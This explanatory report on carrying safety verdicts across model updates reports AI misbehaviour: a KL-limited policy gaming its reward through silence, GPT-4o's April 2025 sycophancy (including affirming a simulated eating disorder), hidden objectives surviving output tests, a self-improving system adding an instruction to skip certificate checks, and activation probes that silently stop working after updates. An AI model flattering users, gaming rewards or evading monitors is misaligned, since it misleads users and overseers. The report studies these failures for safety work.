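The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the policy used much of its permitted divergence early on to establish the silence, after which continuing it added almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. With a limit of 10 nats, it stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, with these results.

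| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base and 20-nat teacher | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| Base and 10-nat teacher | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's prediction of it. They also doubled the length of the conversation while keeping the same total limit, which halved the divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20.

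The experiment used one toy task, six usable training runs and a weak model as the judge. It supports the step in the argument where a policy incurs a one-time penalty for switching to a simple behaviour that is unlikely under the base version. The researchers acknowledge that it does not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

### Don't do anything I mightn't do

The proposed alternative is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. The imitator keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models give one action probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 and the only other action 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the imitator uses 0.8 and 0.05. The remaining 0.15 is the probability that it stops and asks a person for help. As long as the set includes a correct model of the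 trusted people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do, so any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the people.

This closes the gap between the predictor and the people, but it doesn't change the rare-event calculation. Anything the people do once in a million times can still rise to a probability of 9.5% at a divergence of 1 nat, and only things they never do are excluded. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a simple substitute, such as a handful of separately trained models, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

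In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader raised a different objection, that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Curing malaria might take steps that no person would think of, even though people would recognise the result as good. The paper concedes that any such penalty could limit superhuman performance. Another reader suggested also checking whether a summary of the model's behaviour looks normal, because a strange policy with a low divergence per token might have a strange summary. By the grouping argument, sorting texts by their summaries cannot raise the divergence and may lower it, so the summaries would need a tighter limit of their own.

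### When closeness carries a verdict over

Suppose tests on randomly drawn prompts have put the base version's failure rate below 0.1%. If an update makes no answer more than *e* times as likely, the new failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.27%. If the update is limited only to an average KL divergence of 1 nat from the base version, the new rate could be 22%. A finding that failures are rare enough therefore still holds under the ratio limit, provided that failures *e* times as frequent would be acceptable. It can hold under a KL limit only if that limit is far smaller than 1 nat or the tested failure rate was far below the acceptable one.

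A finite divergence from the base version guarantees that the new version will never produce an output only if the base version gives that output a probability of exactly zero. Language models usually have no such zeros, because they compute their probabilities with softmax, which never gives exactly zero. The verdict of "never" must also concern the base version's own probabilities, so confidence in the people whose text it learned from is not enough. If a prompt triggers a hidden behaviour in the base version, staying close to that version on that prompt preserves the behaviour.

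Repeated updates weaken both limits. Two updates of 1 nat, each measured from the version before, can raise an event's probability from one in a million to 9.5% and then to 68%. Ratio limits multiply, so ten updates that each allow a factor of *e* can raise the same one-in-a-million probability to 2.2%. Measuring every version against one fixed reference prevents this build-up, but every later version must then stay within the same limit of that reference.

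## The same answers from a different computation: networks that learn modular addition

Limiting how much a model's outputs change does not restrict how the model computes them. A neural network can switch from recalling stored answers to calculating them partway through training, and researchers have traced one such switch closely enough to show what checking only the difference between versions would have missed.

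### From stored answers to a method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. The network had one layer, with four attention heads (parts that combine information from different positions in the input) and 512 neurons. They also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training.

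Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By examining the finished network's weights and internal values, the researchers worked out how it adds:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes the sine and cosine of 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number called a frequency.
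2. It combines the two numbers with identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the sine and cosine for *a* + *b*.
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

A single frequency barely separates right answers from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

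### What the tests missed

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much earlier versions of the network relied on it. They used the loss, which is high when a network gives the correct answers a low probability. For the "excluded loss", they removed the five frequencies from the network's scores and calculated the loss on the training pairs. If this loss rises, the network has come to depend on the trigonometric method for answers it had previously memorised. For the "restricted loss", they kept only the five frequencies, so a fall means the method is working better.

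| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on other pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | falls | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | stays low | suddenly falls | levels off | keeps falling |

Suppose a developer treats the network at epoch 1,400 as the base version and the one at epoch 14,000 as the update. Both answer essentially all of the 3,830 training pairs correctly, so a comparison on those pairs finds no change. For randomly drawn inputs, that result would normally put the overall disagreement rate below about 0.08%, at 95% confidence. But the two versions disagree on most of the other 8,939 pairs. The calculation fails because the base version had memorised the pairs used in the comparison. The same can happen with a language model if the test questions appeared in its training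 data.

This update was an improvement, but the comparison would give the same result if the versions were swapped. A developer could replace the later network with the earlier one, which cannot add most pairs correctly, and still see a perfect score on the test.

Testing on the other pairs would reveal the difference between epochs 1,400 and 14,000, but not the change between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. During that earlier period the loss was flat on both sets of pairs, but the rising excluded loss showed that the network was getting more and more of its training answers by calculation. The network had mostly built the general method before any ordinary test could detect it, because what remained of the memorised answers still outweighed the calculation on the other pairs.

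An assessor could not easily have used these measures during training, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network, and other training runs used different ones. They suggest a version of the excluded loss that tries all 56 possible frequencies, but it would still apply only to this task, and they had no way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. The delay also depends on the set-up. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately, and those trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never generalised. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reproduced the pattern outside transformers, in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

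### Two methods that are both always right

Two networks can also work differently inside even when both get every answer right. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found two main methods. The "Clock" method adds angles, as the network above does. The "Pizza" method places the two numbers on a circle and finds the point halfway between them.

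A clock face shows how the Pizza method works. The point halfway between 1 and 5 lies on the line from 3 to 9, and so does the point halfway between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their halfway point is always the centre of the clock, whatever their sum. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. The Pizza network in the paper got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Clock network got 100% with three.

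The two networks give the same answers with different slack. In the Clock method, the correct answer's score does not depend on how far apart the two numbers, *a* and *b*, are. In the Pizza method, each circle multiplies that score by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)|. On the network's circle with *k* = 17, two numbers that are 26 apart get less than 3% of the score that two equal numbers get. An assessor who had measured slack on a Clock network therefore could not assume that a Pizza network had the same slack, even after checking that all 3,481 answers matched.

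Zhong and colleagues found two measures that tell the methods apart. The first measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in either input, and was 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network. The second runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the two input numbers. It was 0.17 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock. Neither network was an update of the other, and they differed in how they used attention, so the experiment does not show how often an update would switch between methods.

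Later papers dispute how different the methods are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that both carry out the same geometric operation through different intermediate steps, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also looks for a common algorithm. A claim that an update preserved the mechanism should therefore state the level of detail at which the mechanism stayed the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is. Its demonstrations include pretrained language models.

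### An old ability under a thin change

An update can also change a model's outputs while leaving most of its computation intact. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a network could get the right answer by counting the *a*s and adding one. After fine-tuning with small training steps, the networks seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored it. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. Larger training steps sometimes changed the underlying computation too.

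They then ran an experiment closer to ordinary language modelling. They took a model that wrote short children's stories, fine-tuned it to stop including plot twists, and compared it with a model that had never trained on stories with twists. An automatic classifier detected a twist in 12% of each model's stories. They then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps the fine-tuned model included a twist in 56% of its stories and the other model in 31%, and after 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%. Almost all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably tiny. But the loss also fell much faster for models that had previously been able to write twists.

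Comparing outputs before the extra training would not have distinguished these two models, because the difference appeared only with that update. This may also be why some of the backdoors in the second section came back during further training. If fine-tuning only covers up a behaviour, a finding that the model no longer shows it may not hold for later versions.

### How updates change circuits in language models

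In larger models, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour, and they have found that fine-tuning affects these in different ways. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists one study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit and another in which training on human preferences led a model to bypass an ability without removing it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared models at their best performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the base version's circuit than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers.

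A circuit can change considerably while the behaviour it produces stays the same. The language model pythia-1b learned early in pretraining to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys are". *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that information about whether the subject was singular or plural first travelled mainly through an attention head in layer 15, and later through one in layer 13. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter roughly halved the size of the circuits behind the behaviours it studied. An assessor who rejected every update that altered a circuit would approve few updates.

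Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models with 8 or 9 billion weights to refuse harmful requests, using example answers, example answers with written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, or preferences between answers. In all three models, training on reasoning produced a distinct internal pattern for refusal. On a large set of attacks against Qwen3-8B, 36.6% succeeded against the version trained with reasoning and 35.3% against the version trained without it. But the version trained with reasoning refused 24.0% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the other refused 62.4%. An assessor who compared the two versions only on the attacks would have missed this difference. A second output test was enough to find it, and the study does not show that the internal change caused it.

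### Whether an internal monitor still works

Some developers inspect a model's internals continuously with a probe. A probe multiplies the model's internal values at one layer by fixed numbers and adds the results to get a score, such as how harmful a request is. Developers fit those numbers to labelled examples from a particular version of the model, so the numbers may no longer measure the same thing after an update.

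Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two language models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, than to a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Update | Cases | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
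|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Low-rank adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Low-rank adapter merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Low-rank adapter on a quantized model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

In a smaller follow-up, new probes fitted to the updated models recovered nearly all the lost performance. The information was therefore usually still in the models, but in a form the old probes could not detect. A developer relying on an old probe would get no warning, because the probe would still produce scores.

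In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found more encouraging results. He fitted probes for harmful requests to four pretrained models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. In the successors, the direction in the internal values that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But AUC on the XSTest prompt collection changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. A probe measures internal values along a single direction, so changes at right angles to it do not affect the score.

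The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan also used XSTest, for a probe related to refusals. That probe's AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 7.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for probes that detect personal information. Whether a probe's AUC holds up seems to depend heavily on what the probe detects, so a good result for one probe is weak evidence about another.

A monitor can also fail in practice even though its AUC stays stable. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, but a working monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in a second collection on the base versions. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the models trained on written reasoning.

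Repairing a probe can take little work. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both versions and fitted a map from the new internal values to the old ones, so that the old probe could be used on the new version. In a further test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used such maps to transfer probes and similar tools between 110 pairs of models, but how well the tools worked depended on which prompts were used to fit the map. A map fitted to ordinary requests might therefore fail on the unusual ones that it is most important for a safety monitor to catch. To find out, the developer has to test the repaired probe on labelled examples from the new version.

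### When a change of mechanism matters

If someone has proved that both versions give the same output on every relevant input, the mechanism doesn't matter for a property of the outputs. Someone who needs sums modulo 59 can run a Clock network and a Pizza network on all 3,481 pairs and, if the answers match, use either one. The proofs for pruned networks give the same assurance over infinite input sets. Requiring the circuits to match too would only rule out good updates.

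If the assessor has compared the versions on only a sample of inputs, the mechanism can be the main reason to trust the model on other inputs. An assessor who found the trigonometric method in the addition network would have good reason to expect correct sums for untested pairs. An update that replaced the method with memorised answers to the test pairs would remove that reason without changing any test result. Instead of inspecting the mechanism, the assessor can use a large random sample that neither version has trained on. For rare inputs and inputs that an attacker chooses, however, the assessor has to rely more on knowing how the model works.

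The mechanism matters most if the old verdict was about the model's internals. Suppose an investigation like Anthropic's search for a hidden objective clears a base version, and the developer then fine-tunes it. Matching answers from the two versions cannot show that the new one is also free of hidden objectives, because a model that conceals an objective may give the same answers as one that has none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most interpretability research studies a trained model as if it were static. Its findings describe the version the researchers inspected, so a developer who wants to rely on them after fine-tuning has to repeat the inspection.

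## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

A developer can test a new version's outputs in several ways and still miss a large change in behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was too sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong or about to do something harmful. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

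OpenAI wrote that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

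### What OpenAI changed in training

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI separately tested many small adjustments to the training, combined them into one model and evaluated that model for release. The training included reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which scored answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

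The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

OpenAI stated these changes as fact but was more cautious about how they caused the problem. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first, simpler explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

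Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so it could not show which ones mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train and compare versions that each left out some of the changes. Neither post reports such an experiment.

### What the checks found

OpenAI's release process included four main kinds of check. These included offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, and A/B tests, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

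| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | No separate result in the posts |
| Hands-on trials by experts | Whether answers feel helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's published principles | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
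| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the new version |

The posts give no scores for any of these checks, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the results were.

The doubts came from the expert testers, who were experienced model designers. Some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. Their trials did not explicitly cover sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

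The testers' impressions may seem more decisive in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had found earlier updates slightly off when nothing was wrong, so the incident does not establish how reliable such warnings are. It does show that a check not limited to known problems can be useful.

### No release test measured sycophancy

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published principles, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of its release process. In terms of the inference in the first section, OpenAI did not know how much slack the base version had on sycophancy or how far the update had moved the model, and good results in mathematics and coding could not supply either number.

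The change may have shown up in the A/B test as an improvement. People can prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the new training rewarded answers that earned good ratings. The updated model was therefore likely to get good ratings in the test whether or not its answers had become more useful. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the answers were more useful.

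A short test can also miss behaviour that develops during a conversation. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who pressed eight other models for agreement over five messages. Of the sycophantic failures identified by an automated judge, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a comparison of only first replies would have missed most of them.

### Changes that look harmless separately

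OpenAI's tentative explanation also raises a problem for developers who approve changes one at a time. Suppose the existing rewards favour a candid answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and a new signal from user ratings and a change to memory each favour the flattering answer by 2. Either change alone would leave the candid answer ahead, but both together would put the flattering answer ahead by 1 point.

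| Changes in the update | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| User ratings only | 1 |
| Memory only | 1 |
| Both | −1 |

With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but both changes together train the model to flatter. Small losses add up here as they would over successive updates, except that they all arrive in one release.

If the effects add up, an assessor can find the problem by measuring how much each change reduces the lead. The two reductions total 4 points, which is more than the slack of 3. But the effects may not add up. A memory of a user's opinions might encourage sycophancy only once the training also rewards agreement, because the memory then supplies opinions for the model to agree with. In that case, the memory change could pass even a precise test for sycophancy when a developer tests it alone.

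Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since ten changes can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. But a developer doesn't need to test them all, because users will get only one. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model rather than relying only on its approval of the separate changes, but that evaluation included no test for sycophancy. Such a test could have revealed a combined effect even without identifying which changes were responsible.

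### What OpenAI promised and later published

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (invented facts) as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on trials more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a version before release.

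OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. A similar misjudgment could lead a developer to skip a full assessment under any rule that requires one only after a large change.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. This time OpenAI also measured sycophancy itself in early A/B tests, and found it 69% less common with gpt-5-main for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The size of these improvements suggests that GPT-4o still showed some sycophancy after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

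OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, and a model can learn to exploit the mistakes in such a score. If the offline test scored answers in much the same way, the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

OpenAI later added a test for emotional reliance, one of the research topics that had not been part of its release process in April. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced the test and compared the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October.

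By 2026 OpenAI was also comparing versions on real conversations. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply and used an automatic labeller to look for forbidden content. OpenAI used the comparison to predict that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while forbidden responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. This method can find small changes on realistic inputs, but only in behaviours that the developer has chosen to label. It also cannot show how a user would react to several sycophantic answers in a row, because it replaces only the last reply.

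The GPT-5.6 card no longer has a separate heading for sycophancy, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) among its safety, health and alignment headings. OpenAI may measure sycophancy under another name, for example in the GPT-5.6 card's forecasts of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. The Astra card reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18.

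OpenAI now documents smaller releases more fully than it did the April update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October 2026 update and lists tests on mental health, hallucinations and deception. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published later that month for GPT-6.1 Terra, lists similar tests.

An outside test found that sycophancy was still a problem in GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested it on 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, and it failed in 27.4% of them. The researchers favoured scenarios that another model had failed, so this figure does not estimate how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use.

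A system prompt telling Astra to prioritise accuracy cut the failure rate to 3.1%. But in a separate set of 110 conversations about users' feelings and choices, the same prompt raised the rate of cold or dismissive responses from 0.9% to 15.5%. A developer who responded to the April incident by adding only a sycophancy test would have missed this problem and approved the prompt. Another prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making Astra colder than it was originally. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

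### Updates that leave the weights alone

OpenAI's emergency fix on 27 April changed the system prompt, not the weights, so a comparison of weights would have missed it. Such a comparison can also miss changes to memory and tools, and because memory differs between users, two people may get different behaviour from identical weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an AI system that could rewrite a task-performing agent's instructions. After encountering test tasks with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority had verified, the system added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further development on clean tests. Proof that the weights had changed little could not have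 revealed that instruction. An assessor who wants to carry over a verdict on such a system has to treat its prompts, memory and tools as part of the version and test them together with the model.

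## Successive updates to medical software

A developer can check every update carefully and still end up with a much worse product, because small losses that each pass the check can add up. Statisticians described this problem in drug trials before it arose with AI. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines it for software that helps doctors diagnose disease.

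At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms and required a separate review of later updates. It had just proposed that a manufacturer could submit a list of planned changes and a procedure for approving them. Once the FDA accepted both, the manufacturer could release updates without asking the agency again. The proposal did not specify what the approval procedure should require, so Feng and colleagues compared several possibilities.

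### Bio-creep

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by more than a stated margin. Doctors might accept a slightly less effective drug because it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, because the results depend on which patients take part. Statisticians therefore calculate a range of plausible values for the difference, and the new drug passes if even the worst value in that range is within the margin.

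Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. A drug passes if its cure rate is plausibly between 4 points lower and 1 point higher than the old drug's. A second drug, with a range from 7 points lower to 4 points higher, fails because its trial was too small to rule out a loss of more than 5 points, even though both ranges have the same midpoint.

Drugs can become steadily less effective when companies compare each new drug with the latest one that passed. If the first drug cures 80% of patients and each successor's cure rate is 4 percentage points lower than the one before, every successor can pass, but the fifth drug cures only 64%. Feng and colleagues call this decline "bio-creep", a term they take from a 2008 article by Fleming on non-inferiority trials.

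They consider the risk greater for software, because a manufacturer can produce updates quickly and study how earlier versions performed before designing the next one. Some manufacturers also have a motive to make pointless changes. Drug companies have used them to extend patents, to make comparison harder for competitors and to sell a supposedly improved product. Accuracy can also decline without bad intent, for example if a manufacturer simplifies its software to use fewer measurements from each patient.

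### How acceptable updates add up to a worse product

Assessors usually report two measures of how accurate diagnostic software is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. ContaCT, a program that checks brain scans for blocked large arteries, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% when its manufacturer evaluated it.

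Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable relative to a reference version if no measure falls by more than the margin and at least one measure rises. This lets a manufacturer give up a little sensitivity for more specificity, or the reverse.

In one of their simulations, they exploit this rule with a margin of 5 points. Each proposed version loses 2.5 points on one measure and gains 1.25 on the other, and the two measures swap roles at every update. The table shows the true accuracy of such a series, starting from 80% on both measures.

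| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable relative to the previous version? | Acceptable relative to the first version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.00% | 80.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% | yes | yes |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | yes | no |
| 3 | 76.25% | 80.00% | yes | no |
| 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% | yes | no |
| 8 | 75.00% | 75.00% | yes | no |

After two updates, the software is worse than the original on both measures. After eight, it has lost the whole 5-point margin on both, although every update passed. Eight more updates would lower both by another 5 points.

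The rule also lets a manufacturer switch back and forth indefinitely between the original and the first update, because each is acceptable relative to the other. The manufacturer could call every switch an update.

A margin of zero would prevent the decline, because each version would be at least as good as its predecessor on both measures, and so at least as good as the first. But it would also block many harmless updates. If an update leaves sensitivity unchanged, a test that wrongly passes 5% of borderline cases will accept it as "no worse" only about 5% of the time.

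### Which version to compare with

Feng and colleagues kept the margin fixed and varied the reference. The next table shows how far sensitivity could fall under each choice if the tests were error-free.

| Each update must be acceptable relative to | Lowest sensitivity allowed with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| the latest approved version | no fixed limit |
| the first version | 5 points below the first version |
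| every approved version | 5 points below the best approved version so far |

Suppose the first version has a sensitivity of 70%, a later one reaches 80%, and an update may be at most 5 percentage points below any version it is compared with. The next update's sensitivity could then fall to 65% if it is compared only with the first version, but no lower than 75% if it is compared with every approved version.

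Real tests can pass an unacceptable version by mistake, and this becomes more likely as a manufacturer proposes more versions. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies that compare each proposal with every approved version and also limit these errors.

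Their stricter policy allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps. A bad approval is one that is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier. The policy works as follows:

1. Give each new proposal a share of the total error allowance. An even split between 15 proposals would let each bad one pass with a probability of at most 1.3%.
2. Test the proposal against the approved versions from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. To get through wrongly, a bad proposal has to pass a test against the first version it is unacceptable to, so a longer list of versions does not raise the risk.
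3. Return the share to the allowance once the test has dropped out of the window.

The more flexible policy also returns some of the allowance when a new version proves better than an earlier benchmark. A manufacturer with a record of real improvements can therefore get further updates approved sooner.

### What the simulations found

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average sensitivity of the software in use over the whole period, so a policy does badly if it approves bad versions or delays good ones. The results for specificity were similar, except in the simulation with growing training data, where specificity started higher.

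| Policy | Gradually worse proposals | Proposals that rise and fall | Growing training data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 76.2% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with latest version | 76.1% | 79.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Compare with first version | 78.1% | 76.6% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all, strict error limit | 78.4% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
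| Compare with all, flexible error limit | 78.4% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

The gradually worse proposals, made over 200 time steps, followed the pattern in the earlier example. Comparing each proposal with the latest version led to about nine approvals on average, and by the end sensitivity had fallen from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Both losses exceed the 5-point margin set for each update. The other policies each approved only about one update, and final performance was within about a point of the original.

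The policy that compared each proposal with the first version did badly when the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved. The first version had a sensitivity of 69.7%, so almost any later version looked good by comparison. The policy approved about 42 updates, including many that were worse than the version they replaced, and finished with a sensitivity of 74.9%. The policies that compared each proposal with the latest approved version, or with every approved version, finished at about 80%. Of the policies that allowed updates, only the one that approved everything did worse.

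This result limits the case for a fixed reference but does not refute it. The final version of the software was still better than the first, so if the first had been judged accurate enough, the final version would have been too. But comparing updates with the first version does not prevent later improvements from being lost, and patients who had benefited from those improvements would have been worse off.

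The policies with error limits avoided both failures but delayed updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, their average sensitivity was 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than with comparison against the latest version alone. The paper's text also mentions a 4% gap between final versions, but its results table shows all the updating policies finishing at about 80%. With growing training data, the error limits lowered sensitivity by 1.5 points compared with testing against the latest version and by almost 10 points compared with approving everything. Approving everything works well if every proposal is an improvement, but a regulator cannot know that in advance.

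The error limits also cover only a limited window of updates, so an expected 0.2 bad approvals in 15 steps could become about two in 150. Extending the window to cover all future updates would use up the allowance and eventually stop the policy from approving anything. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts might carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

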